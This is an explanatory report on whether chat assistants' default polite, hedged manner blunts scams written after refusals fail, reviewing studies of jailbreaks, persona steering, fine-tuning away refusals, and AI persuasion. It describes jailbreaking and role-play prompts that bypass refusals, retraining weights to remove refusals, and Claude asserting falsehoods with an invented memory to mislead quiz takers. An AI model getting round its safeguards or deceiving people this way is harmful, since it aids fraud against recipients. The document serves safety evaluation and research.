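# Whether an AI assistant's default manner weakens misuse after refusals fail

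## What the claim says and how it can be measured

Developers train chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse certain requests, including requests for help with fraud. Training also gives the assistants a recognisable manner, which tends to be polite, warm, cautious and thorough. People sometimes get past the refusals, but a scam the assistant then writes may still have its usual manner, and a mild, wordy scam may fool fewer people than a sharp one. If so, the manner would act as a weak second line of defence. Few researchers have tested the idea directly.

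Suppose a fraudster has talked an assistant into writing a letter that pretends to come from the recipient's bank. The page-long letter thanks the customer for their patience, says that there may possibly be a problem with the account, invites them to look into it whenever convenient, and adds that they are welcome to ring their branch if anything seems unclear. Some of this might protect the recipient. A reader in no hurry has time to think, and one who rings the branch will learn that the letter is a fake. It is harder to tell whether the courtesy helps, because real banks also write courteously, and a page of well-ordered prose may look more like a bank's work than three curt lines would.

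In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested phishing emails, which try to lure the reader into opening a link or giving away a password. They sent 108 older volunteers emails written by several commercial models, and 12 of the volunteers clicked. We can't tell whether the models' manner kept that number down, because nobody in the study received the same emails written in a different manner.

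### How an assistant gets its manner

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, describes two main stages in building a chat model. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from enormous quantities of text. The result is a *base model*, which only continues whatever text a user supplies. In *post-training*, developers teach the model to follow instructions by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding the outputs that people prefer.

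A base model can continue a pirate's speech as readily as a lawyer's. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe post-training as teaching the model to play one character, the "AI Assistant". To find out what that character is like, they had three openly available models answer 240 questions, sometimes as themselves and sometimes in one of 275 other roles. They recorded the models' internal activity, meaning the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and checked which personality traits the default activity most resembled. The nearest traits included calm and methodical for Google's Gemma, pensive and meticulous for Alibaba's Qwen, and patient, diplomatic and supportive for Meta's Llama. These traits are similar, but a finding about one assistant's manner may not apply to another's.

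The *default manner* is the style and personality that a chat model shows when nobody asks for a different one. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbot design, notes that chatbots typically come with a single friendly, helpful persona, and that a prompt describing a different character can override it.

A *refusal* is a model declining a request that its developer trained or instructed it not to fulfil. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to fulfil such a request anyway. Refusals can also fail without a jailbreak when nothing in the request looks wrong. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, points out that safeguards work less well on harmless-looking exchanges whose purpose becomes clear only over a long conversation.

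Researchers tend to score a jailbreak as either a success or a failure. Heiding and Lermen counted a reply as jailbroken if it contained phishing content, even when the model had attached a disclaimer. That is the right rule for a test of refusals, but it gives a weak scam the same score as a convincing one. Any protection from the default manner would come from making scams weaker, which this score doesn't measure.

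Four traits could make that difference. Hedging weakens a claim with words such as "perhaps" or "in my opinion". Length gives the reader more to get through, but it also leaves room for more facts. Politeness and warmth could make a threat slower to reach its point, or make a stranger seem trustworthy. Reluctance to deceive is not a matter of style, because a model that has agreed to write the bank letter may still leave out the lie on which the letter depends. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, write that an assistant's persona influences both its surface behaviour and its apparent values, so the same training may well produce both the style and the scruples. But a model could have one without the other, so evidence about wording cannot replace evidence about honesty.

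### Four premises

"The assistant's manner protects people" sounds like one claim. It needs four things to be true.

1. **The manner remains when a refusal fails.** The input that gets the model to write the scam does not also change how the model writes.
2. **The manner lowers the effect on the recipient.** Fewer people click, pay or change their minds than if the same model had written the same message differently.
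3. **Attackers leave the manner in place.** They send what the model first gives them, or something close to it.
4. **The manner is stable enough to count on.** It holds up over long conversations, across models and from one release to the next.

The claim can fail at premise 3 even if premise 2 holds. An experiment might prove that long, hedged scam letters catch fewer people, but that would protect nobody if fraudsters routinely ask for shorter, firmer ones. In the example that Heiding and Lermen print, the person making the request specified a length and a tone, so the email was not written in the assistant's default manner.

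Premise 4 matters mostly to developers. The other three premises could all be true this month by luck, but a developer who relies on the default manner as a safeguard needs them to stay true. Lu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they will. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character, and they observed models drifting away from it in some kinds of conversation.

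### Weaker than what?

The claim that an AI assistant's default manner weakens a scam could mean that the text is weaker than what the fraudster would have written without AI, or that it is weaker than what the same model would have written in another manner. One can be true while the other is false.

The comparison with no AI is called *uplift*, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as the change in human capability or performance that comes from having access to AI. Both comparisons are used in a *safety case*, a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the developer estimates the risk with no assistant deployed, then the risk from an assistant without safeguards, then how much the safeguards reduce that risk. If the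 default manner protects anyone, it counts as one of the safeguards. The risk the assistant adds for the public is still the difference between the risk with safeguards and the risk with no assistant.

For the comparison between manners, a simple ratio will do. Let D be the effect of a message in the default manner, and B the effect of the message when the manner changes and all else stays equal. Then

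shortfall = 1 − D/B

The shortfall is the share of the attainable effect lost when the default manner stays in place. In an invented example, 6 of every 100 people who receive the bank letter in the default manner click on its link. The same model then rewrites the letter in another manner, keeping the story, supposed sender and link the same, and 8 in 100 click. The shortfall is 1 − 6/8, or 25%.

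Suppose that the fraudster, writing unaided, would have got 4 clicks per 100 letters. The default letter gets 6, which is 25% fewer than the 8 the model could have achieved but 50% more than the fraudster's own. The 25% shortfall is the wrong basis for judging safety, because it compares the default letter with the model's best letter instead of the fraudster's. If the fraudster could have got 7 clicks unaided, the default letter would have done worse than their own, and the rewritten one better. The shortfall is 25% in both cases, so it doesn't measure uplift.

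A few properties of the ratio are worth having in mind before any real data arrive:

- It can be negative. If politeness makes a scam more believable, D exceeds B and the default manner is helping the fraudster.
- Volume can cancel it. With a shortfall of 25%, the fraudster needs to send about 133 letters to get the clicks that 100 better ones would have brought, and for email the extra 33 cost next to nothing.
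- It shrinks with every attacker who changes the manner. If only one fraudster in four leaves it in place, and all send equally many letters, the loss across all of them is about 6% instead of 25%.
- B depends on which other manner the experimenter tried. A better alternative would raise B, so a study that tests a single rewrite may understate the shortfall.

An experimenter needs roughly 2,500 recipients for each version to tell 6 clicks per 100 from 8, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 emails in all, which was enough to show that the emails could work but far too few to detect a difference this small.

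Researchers have already measured a similar effect, the loss of accuracy after a jailbreak succeeds. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the "tax" as the share of a model's accuracy that is lost, and reports losses of up to 92%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6, and recommends that safety cases not rely on this loss. Both papers count right answers to test questions. A scam letter has no right answer, and a model can keep all its knowledge of biology while writing in any tone, so neither figure measures a shortfall caused by the assistant's default manner. The trend is still a reason to doubt that misuse will continue to be weakened in this way as models improve.

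### Clicks, compliance and changed minds

The D and B in the formula have to be effects on people, which studies measure in several ways. The *click rate* is the share of recipients who open the link in a phishing email. *Compliance* is the share who do what the message asks, such as typing in a password, signing a petition or sending money. (Papers on jailbreaks also say that a model "complies", but they use the word in a different sense.) *Attitude change* is the change in what people say they believe, often in percentage points. For example, if average agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale is 58 among people who read a message and 50 among similar people who did not, the effect is 8 points. Unlike click rates, attitude change requires this comparison group, because people may already hold opinions before they read the message.

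Even the click rate, the simplest of these measures, is hard to compare across studies. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 staff of a Californian hospital system through eight months of simulated phishing. The average click rate ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy, a seventeenfold difference due to the choice of pretext. An effect of style would have to be enormous to be detectable against that variation, so a study that changes the story along with the manner has not measured a shortfall. The click rate also depends on the denominator. Heiding and Lermen's 12 clicks give a rate of 11% per volunteer but about 4.5% per email, since most volunteers got more than one email.

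A click is also only one step towards harm. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of them, submitted credentials in 2.99% of the cases where the exercise asked for any, and reported 5.62% of the emails as suspicious. These measures can also change by different amounts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, describes data from the security firm Pistachio in which clicks fell by 27% between the sixth and twelfth months of a training programme, while leaks of credentials fell by 41%. Those drops have nothing to do with writing style, but if a change of style had produced them, it would have counted as a shortfall of 27% measured by clicks or 41% measured by leaked credentials.

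The gap between attitudes and actions is wider. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models talked with British adults about real petitions, while a control group chatted with a model about something neutral. The conversations about petitions raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. They also shifted attitudes, but the versions that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. But the small number of points is less likely to explain the ranking of strategies, because the strategy built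 on supplying information did best on attitudes and worst on signatures.

Shortfalls in attitude points should not be averaged with shortfalls in clicks, even though the shortfall is a ratio and its units cancel. The main reason is that a manner that makes a message a third less effective at changing opinions might make it no less effective at getting a signature or a bank transfer. Counting manipulative phrases in a model's output cannot replace either measurement, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) keeps such counts separate from the effects on people.

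Some comparisons give the same result whether they measure attitudes or actions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI did better than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, both at changing attitudes and at raising real donations. This compares AI with people, so it bears on uplift. Hackenburg and colleagues compared one way of prompting a model with another, which is much closer to what a shortfall measures, and there the results for attitudes and actions no longer agreed.

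## What is left of the assistant's manner after a refusal fails

Evidence about clicks, signatures and changed minds is relevant to the claim only if the model keeps its default manner when it writes the scam. Whether this premise (premise 1) holds depends on how the refusal failed. The request may look harmless and so not trigger a refusal. The user may have got the model to play a character who wouldn't refuse. Or someone may have altered the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers it learned in training, so that it no longer refuses at all.

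The assistant's manner is most likely to last when the request looks harmless, because the model is then doing its ordinary job. When the model plays another character, the manner may disappear along with the refusals, because both belong to the assistant character it has stopped playing. If the manner disappears whenever refusals fail, it adds very little protection against misuse.

An assistant also uses one voice when it talks to the user and another when it drafts text for the user to send. A model can write a curt, menacing fake bank letter and add a friendly note offering to revise it. The recipient sees only the letter, so any disclaimer in the note reaches only the fraudster. Studies of an assistant's personality mostly concern the voice it uses with the user, while studies of its prose come closer to what a recipient would read.

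### The style that post-training leaves

Models that have been through post-training ("tuned" models) mostly write differently from base models, as we would expect if post-training gives a model its manner. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) found that language models differ from people in grammar and rhetoric, and that tuned models differ more than base models do. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises the experiment, in which researchers gave each model 500 words of human writing and asked for 500 more. Tuned models used present participial clauses ("hoping to resolve this, we...") two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "verification") 1.5 to 2 times as often.

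Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models and compared each continuation with the human author's own. They scored both texts on six scales devised by the linguist Douglas Biber, each combining grammatical features that tend to occur together. One scale runs from "involved" writing, which is personal and interactive, to "informational" writing. In English, most models' continuations were more informational than the human ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall.

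Post-training may not explain all of that gap. The base models continued the text without being told to, but the tuned models needed an instruction, and instructions also affect style. Milička and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) that ChatGPT had used. With that prompt, its style was closer to that of later OpenAI models than to its own style with a short prompt. Some of ChatGPT's default manner may therefore come from OpenAI's instructions, which people who build their own software on the model can leave out.

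The researchers also found that the chat version of GPT-3.5 and a version that only completes text differed mainly on fiction and hardly at all on press and academic writing. (The completion version had been through some post-training too, so it is not a true base model.) A bank letter is closer to press and academic writing, so a study of stories could easily overstate how much of the assistant's manner would appear in a scam letter.

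*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that newer tuned models use a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than older base models. But it compares models of different generations, so some of the narrowing could come from changes other than tuning.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) compared ten essays by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with ten by the tuned version. It counted em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of machine writing, and formatting marks such as headings and bullet points. The base model produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and 28 formatting marks, while the tuned model produced no em dashes and 5 formatting marks. Post-training made the prose plainer, at least on these two measures. The drop in formatting is the better evidence, because the dash result rests on four dashes in about 8,200 words.

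Other developers' tuned models behave quite differently. In Freeburg's essays, GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, compared with an average of 3.23 in a sample of published human essays. The later GPT-5.4 used only 1.43. A request for plain paragraphs without formatting cut the rate to 0.19 for Opus 4.6 but only to 9.10 for GPT-4.1. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can run the base versions of these models, so we don't know whether post-training added the dashes. Still, a habit can be strong in one company's model, absent from another's, and nearly gone a few releases later.

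The effects of length can also be mistaken for a separate trait. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) had eight pairs of base and tuned models take over one side of real conversations, and measured how often their replies reused grammatical constructions from the previous turn, as people tend to do with each other. The odds of reuse were 56% higher for tuned models than for base models. But the tuned models' replies also contained more constructions, which gives more chances for a match. With the number of constructions held constant, the odds were about 40% lower, so the extra reuse came from longer replies, though it might have looked like attentiveness to the other speaker.

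Post-training leaves measurable habits in a model's prose, and these can last. But much of the evidence concerns the use of participles and dashes, and courtesy and caution could differ.

### When the request looks harmless

Many requests that would help a fraudster are ordinary office work, such as tidying, shortening or translating a letter. To see how such work affects a model's character, Lu and colleagues had AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma, Qwen and Llama. They tracked how close the internal activity of Gemma, Qwen and Llama stayed to its default. It stayed within the normal range throughout conversations about coding and writing. Editing, practical how-to questions and well-defined tasks kept it there most reliably. Emotional confessions, questions about the model's own nature and requests for a particular authorial voice pulled it away.

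The assistant's writing habits also persist in the text it drafts, even when they are unwanted. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revising human-written essays cut the number of pronouns by 40–60% and raised the number of adjectives by 57–90%. When told to make only minimal edits, the models still removed 31–56% of the pronouns. People revising similar essays rarely changed the share of any part of speech by more than 5%.

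So premise 1 looks fairly safe here, but the remaining style is formal and impersonal. It suits a bank letter well and differs from the warmth that users notice in conversation.

A long conversation can change the assistant's manner without any jailbreak. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) stopped a real coding session of 1,242 user turns at 12 points and each time asked the model something unrelated, such as which programming language it liked best. After meaningless filler of the same length, a model would typically say that it had no preferences, but after the real session it might just answer "Python". Another AI model graded how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3, and 17 of the 23 models tested lost at least 0.30 points.

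The caution lost in these answers is mostly the model's caution about itself, which is quite different from hedging in a letter. The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues extended the work to 57 sessions, the average loss for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165 points, and scores from five grading models conflicted even on the direction of the change. The differences between models were more robust. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points and GPT-6 almost nothing. The change was already present at the first point measured and declined slightly afterwards. A fraudster who works with an assistant for a whole afternoon may therefore encounter a somewhat different manner from the one developers test in a fresh chat, though the difference varies by model.

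### When the model plays another character

Whether refusals and manner fail together depends partly on what happens inside the model. Researchers can treat the numbers in a model's internal activity as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a pattern in which the numbers change together. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, introduced directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Researchers can use these directions to monitor, strengthen or weaken the traits.

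Lu and colleagues extended the method from single traits to whole characters. From their recordings of each model answering as itself and in other roles, they computed:

Assistant Axis = average activity as the assistant − average activity in other roles

The position of a reply's activity along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default character. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant's end, while ghost and bard lie near the other. The arrangement was nearly the same in all three models studied.

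A model moved far enough along the axis, away from its default character, also loses its usual way of writing. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activity while it runs. When steered away from the assistant, Qwen stopped describing itself as a language model and invented a birthplace in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma, when steered to the extreme, wrote mystical, poetic prose.

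After a refusal fails, the assistant also loses much of its harmlessness. Prompts that assign a character likely to go along with a harmful request raised the share of harmful answers from between 0.5% and 4.5%, depending on the model, to between 65.3% and 88.5%. Steering the models back towards the assistant's character cut harmful answers significantly, but refusals rose only a little. Most of the time, the model went along with the conversation and gave harmless advice instead. The assistant's character seems to provide some protection beyond refusals, and a prompt that replaces the character removes both.

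A gentler intervention gave a similar result. With *activation capping*, the researchers left the activity alone unless it fell below a set level on the axis, and then raised it to that level:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity, v the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ the position of the activity along the axis, and τ the minimum allowed position. If the position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the min term is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5 (for an axis of length 1). If the position is 7, the min term is 0 and the activity stays the same. Enforcing this minimum reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

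But the link between character and harm is loose. Lu and colleagues also had the models play a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question. Models that had moved further from the assistant gave more harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon roles led to many harmful answers, so a model can leave its default manner and still behave well.

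The reverse may matter more for fraud. Models often took on respectable roles such as lawyer or researcher while still describing themselves as an AI, and those roles are close to the assistant. A bank clerk probably is too. A fraudster might need the model to play a criminal to get past the refusal, but the letter itself has to sound as if it came from a bank. A model playing a swindler imitating a clerk could therefore write much as it usually does. Lu and colleagues measured internal activity and harmful content, not hedges or courtesies in the text, so their results can't settle this. The three models they tested were also much less capable than frontier models.

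Imitation leaves traces of a model's usual style. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the style of particular people, and each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster on a statistical map. These traces may have no effect on a victim, however, because a program that compares hundreds of texts can pick up differences that the reader of a single email would miss.

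Models also tend to drop an assigned character as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation and eventually returned to their default patterns of response. Refusals appear able to return along with the default manner. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a prompt had Qwen play a broker of insider information, and it answered several unethical questions in character. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its activity returned to the assistant's range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials. This recovery might hinder a scam that needs weeks of conversation, but not a phishing email, which the model can write in one reply.

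### When someone has altered the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with a copy can train the model further. Nikolić and colleagues taught Llama models to refuse harmless questions in biology or mathematics, then retrained them on ordinary questions and answers. The retrained models mostly stopped refusing and kept most of their accuracy. This shows that a model can lose its refusals without losing ability, but accuracy on maths problems doesn't measure tone.

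Whether the manner survives retraining should depend on the examples used. If they are polite, thorough answers to questions the model used to refuse, nothing in them trains it to write differently, but it will probably pick up another style if the examples are written in one. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which interfering with a single direction inside a model affected whether it refused. If refusals depend on something that narrow, removing them could leave the rest of the assistant's character in place.

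The claim would be strongest if removing a model's refusals left its manner intact. But even that case would be fragile, because anyone who can retrain a model to stop refusing can retrain its style the same way. If the developer has also published the base model, a fraudster can start from that instead, since it never acquired the assistant's manner.

### Loss of ability is a separate matter

A jailbreak can also make a model worse at the task itself, a loss measured by the jailbreak tax. If the model muddles the story halfway through the bank letter, the scam is weaker for a reason unrelated to the assistant's manner.

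The finding goes back to 2024. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a published success rate of 43% and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They concluded that researchers were giving too much credit for the mere absence of a refusal, and proposed another score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

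"Refused" is 1 or 0, and a grading model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. An answer with 0.25 on both gets 0.25, where a simple count of non-refusals would have called it a success. ("Convincing" refers to the answer that the attacker receives. Nobody showed these texts to a potential victim.)

A low score could still mean that the model was unwilling to answer fully, so Souly and colleagues also tested cases where it would be willing. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse, and applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to reduce the quality of the answers most.

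Nikolić and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. They taught the models to refuse questions with known answers, then jailbroke them and marked the results, counting only the questions that the model answered. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves about 94% of a set of school maths problems. One jailbreak lowered that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Some jailbreaks caused almost no loss. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused because of its own safety training, the largest loss was 26%.

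Larger Llama models did not lose less performance to jailbreaks than smaller ones. Among the Claude models that Zhu and colleagues tested, stronger models did lose less, and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort had the smallest average loss. Losses were generally greater on questions that need long reasoning than on questions that mainly need recall. The Llama and Claude results don't strictly contradict each other, since the two studies used different models and jailbreaks, but the Claude results are the better guide to current models.

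Neither team tested persuasion. The loss of ability may be smaller for a task like writing a short scam letter, which needs little extended reasoning, but this is a guess.

The method of Nikolić and colleagues would also work for studying manner. A researcher could teach a model to refuse to write charity appeals, get past the refusal in several ways, and compare the results with appeals the same model wrote before it learned to refuse. Counting the hedges and courtesies in each set would test premise 1 directly, without anyone writing a scam.

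## Hedging and confident wording

The hedged phrase in the invented bank letter, "there may possibly be a problem", gives the customer little reason to hurry. The argument that such hedging protects people assumes that assistants keep hedging when they write to persuade, and that hedged claims persuade less than plain ones. Experiments partly support the second assumption. The first has less support, because models told to persuade people hedged less than human persuaders did.

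### Whether hedged claims persuade less

Early research on hedges came from courtrooms. The anthropologist William O'Barr examined more than 150 hours of testimony and found that defendants and ordinary witnesses used more hedges, such as "I think" and "might", than judges and expert witnesses did. Researchers came to call this style "powerless", and later studies generally found that it counted against the speaker. But powerless speech also includes hesitations and filler words such as "uh", so hedges may not be the cause. *Hedges, Tag Questions, Message Processing, and Persuasion* (Hosman and Siltanen, 2011) tested hedges alongside tag questions, such as the "isn't it?" at the end of a statement. The abstract reports that tag questions and argument quality affected how people judged the speaker and the message, but it lists no effect of hedges.

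The evidence that people trust confident speakers is stronger. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various shares would rise. One adviser's estimates were reasonably accurate, while the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and Wake Forest University reported that two thirds would have hired that one. Price and Stone explain this with a *confidence heuristic*, by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

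Confidence can also lower an adviser's credibility when people see that the adviser was wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had 184 people guess strangers' weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. The adviser was about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right or wrong on the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of those five. They gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who had been wrong. In a second study, participants either couldn't check the adviser's accuracy or had to pay to do so, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying a more confident adviser's track record.

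Someone reading a fake bank letter is in much the same position as the people in that second study. Ringing the branch takes some effort, and a confidently worded letter may make them less likely to do it.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator* describes seven studies of hedging by Demi Oba, Jonah Berger and Reihane Boghrati. Hedges that suggest a high likelihood, such as "likely", persuaded better than weak ones such as "might", and hedges that present a claim as the speaker's own view ("in my opinion") persuaded better than impersonal ones. In both cases the more persuasive hedge made the speaker sound more confident. The advantage of the personal hedge shrank when the message came from a brand, so findings about advice from a person may not carry over to a letter from a bank.

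In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) directly tested hedging by an AI system. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For one group, they replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in half the answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". That group agreed with the AI on 74.8% of questions, compared with 80.9% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. The group that saw hedges was also more accurate (72.8% against 63.9%), apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers.

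Agreement fell to 77.6% with impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but", a drop small enough that it could be chance. But people in that group agreed with 84.7% of the plain answers they saw and only 70.9% of the hedged ones, so impersonal hedges probably do lower agreement.

People without the AI gave the same answers as it did 58.4% of the time. Agreement was 22.5 points higher when the AI never hedged and 16.4 points higher when it used first-person hedges, so hedging reduced the gain by roughly 27%. Hedging every answer might have reduced it further. But the effect might be smaller in a scam letter, because "I'm not sure" is a much blunter admission than "may possibly", and the assistant was speaking for itself. A scam letter is written in the bank's name, and real banks also write that a payment "may" be fraudulent.

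Hedging also made people check answers more often, and that sort of checking would expose a fake letter. Participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of the plain answers in the same group.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found much larger differences between phrases. Reliance on an answer was 4% when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% with "I am certain it's". Participants in the medical experiment also saw a full explanation with linked sources, which may be why a hedge at the start made less difference to them. An open admission of doubt seems to reduce an answer's influence, but the evidence that mild hedges do so is much weaker.

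### How much models hedge in ordinary use

How much a model hedges depends on what it is writing. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that "performed" markers of hesitancy were about twice as dense in model-written texts as in human texts. These markers sound doubtful without real grounds for doubt. Human experts and non-experts used them at nearly the same rate.

In meetings, by contrast, an AI model hedged less than human managers. Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*, took 199 moments from recorded meetings and compared what the project manager said next with what Llama 3.1 8B wrote for the same moment. The managers used 116 hedge words and the model 94. Because the model's turns were longer, that is about 2.5 hedges per 100 words for the managers and 1.2 for the model. The gap may be exaggerated, because the managers'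 turns were selected partly by searching for modal verbs, which include common hedges such as "might".

Models often sound sure when they answer questions. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 96% of GPT-4o's English answers contained a moderate or strong marker of certainty. The researchers had shown the model some examples first, so this was not quite its default manner. In Japanese, 59% of its markers weakened the claim, so hedging can vary by language. In every language tested, people relied too much on answers with the most confident wording.

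Frequent hedging doesn't protect anyone if the hedges are in the wrong place. In the bank letter, a hedge on the branch's opening hours won't make the central lie any less convincing. Models are not good at matching their wording to the facts. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, had nine models, including GPT-5.4, choose phrases such as "very likely" or "somewhat uncertain" to describe simulated predictions. A model usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again, but its choices often didn't follow the size of the numbers, especially when describing uncertainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that models often express uncertainty, but that these expressions don't reliably track how certain the model is.

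Hedges can also disappear when text is rewritten. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models passed texts about artificial sweeteners from one to the next about a hundred times. A cautiously worded text became more assertive, and readers found the result more credible. Readers' intentions changed less, which is another reason not to assume that more credible text leads to more clicks or payments.

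### Models told to persuade

A quiz experiment gives the best evidence on whether models keep hedging when their task is to persuade. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online, 888 to take a quiz and 354 to try to influence the quiz takers' answers. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions. Some were trivia, some were forecasts, and some paired the right answer with an invented one, such as a South American river that doesn't exist.

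A group of 180 people took the quiz alone. The rest chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, assigned at random for each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders had argued for. The quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI and its advice might not be helpful.

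The researchers measured compliance, here the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the persuader's answer. Compliance was 67.5% for Claude and 59.9% for the human persuaders. The rates were close when the persuader argued for the right answer, at 88.6% and 85.1%, and further apart when the persuader argued for a wrong answer, at 45.7% and 35.4%.

People get some questions wrong without anyone's help, so accuracy is a better measure of the harm done. Those who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy was 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude, so Claude lowered accuracy about twice as much as the human did. The researchers got Claude to mislead people by telling it that this was a game its partner had agreed to, without using a jailbreak.

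Claude did this while hedging less than the human persuaders it was competing with. Liu and colleagues counted words from published lists and found that the humans used hedges about 40% more often than the models did. The models used more *maximizers*, which are words such as "completely" or "totally" that express the highest degree.

The published figures imply that Claude used roughly 1.5 hedge words per 100 words, compared with 2.1 for people. But the list of hedges includes "would", "should" and "about", which often express no doubt. In the sample chats, Claude mostly made flat assertions, even when they were false. It told one quiz taker that Darwin sailed on the Endeavour and supported this with an invented memory of a history class. On this evidence, a model asked to persuade largely stops using hedges that a reader would notice.

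It is less clear why Claude's messages lacked caution. The models had instructions to write short, casual messages without disclaimers, so Claude wasn't using its default manner. The missing caution may come partly from those instructions and partly from the task of persuading. Neither explanation supports the argument that hedging protects people, because a fraudster can give similar instructions.

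### Whether confident wording explains the result

To find out why Claude persuaded better, Liu and colleagues used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups runs through some third factor. Suppose that one teacher's pupils get better marks than another's and that this teacher also sets more homework. Homework can explain part of the gap only if two things are true: the first teacher's pupils do more of it, and among pupils with the same teacher, those who do more get better marks. Multiplying the two gives the part of the gap that may be due to homework:

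indirect effect = a × b

In the quiz, a is the difference between Claude and the human persuaders in a measure such as their use of maximizers. The term b is the difference in compliance associated with one more maximizer per 100 words, for the same type of persuader.

Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than people did, and each additional maximizer per 100 words was associated with about 10 more points of compliance. The indirect effect through maximizers was about 1.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 2.8), roughly a fifth of Claude's lead of nearly 8 points.

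Hedges explained none of Claude's lead. Claude hedged less, as the argument requires, but persuaders who hedged more were not less persuasive. They did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, against 14 for people. Length may account for more of its lead than maximizers do. When the researchers analysed all the factors together, they estimated that length contributed 4.8 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

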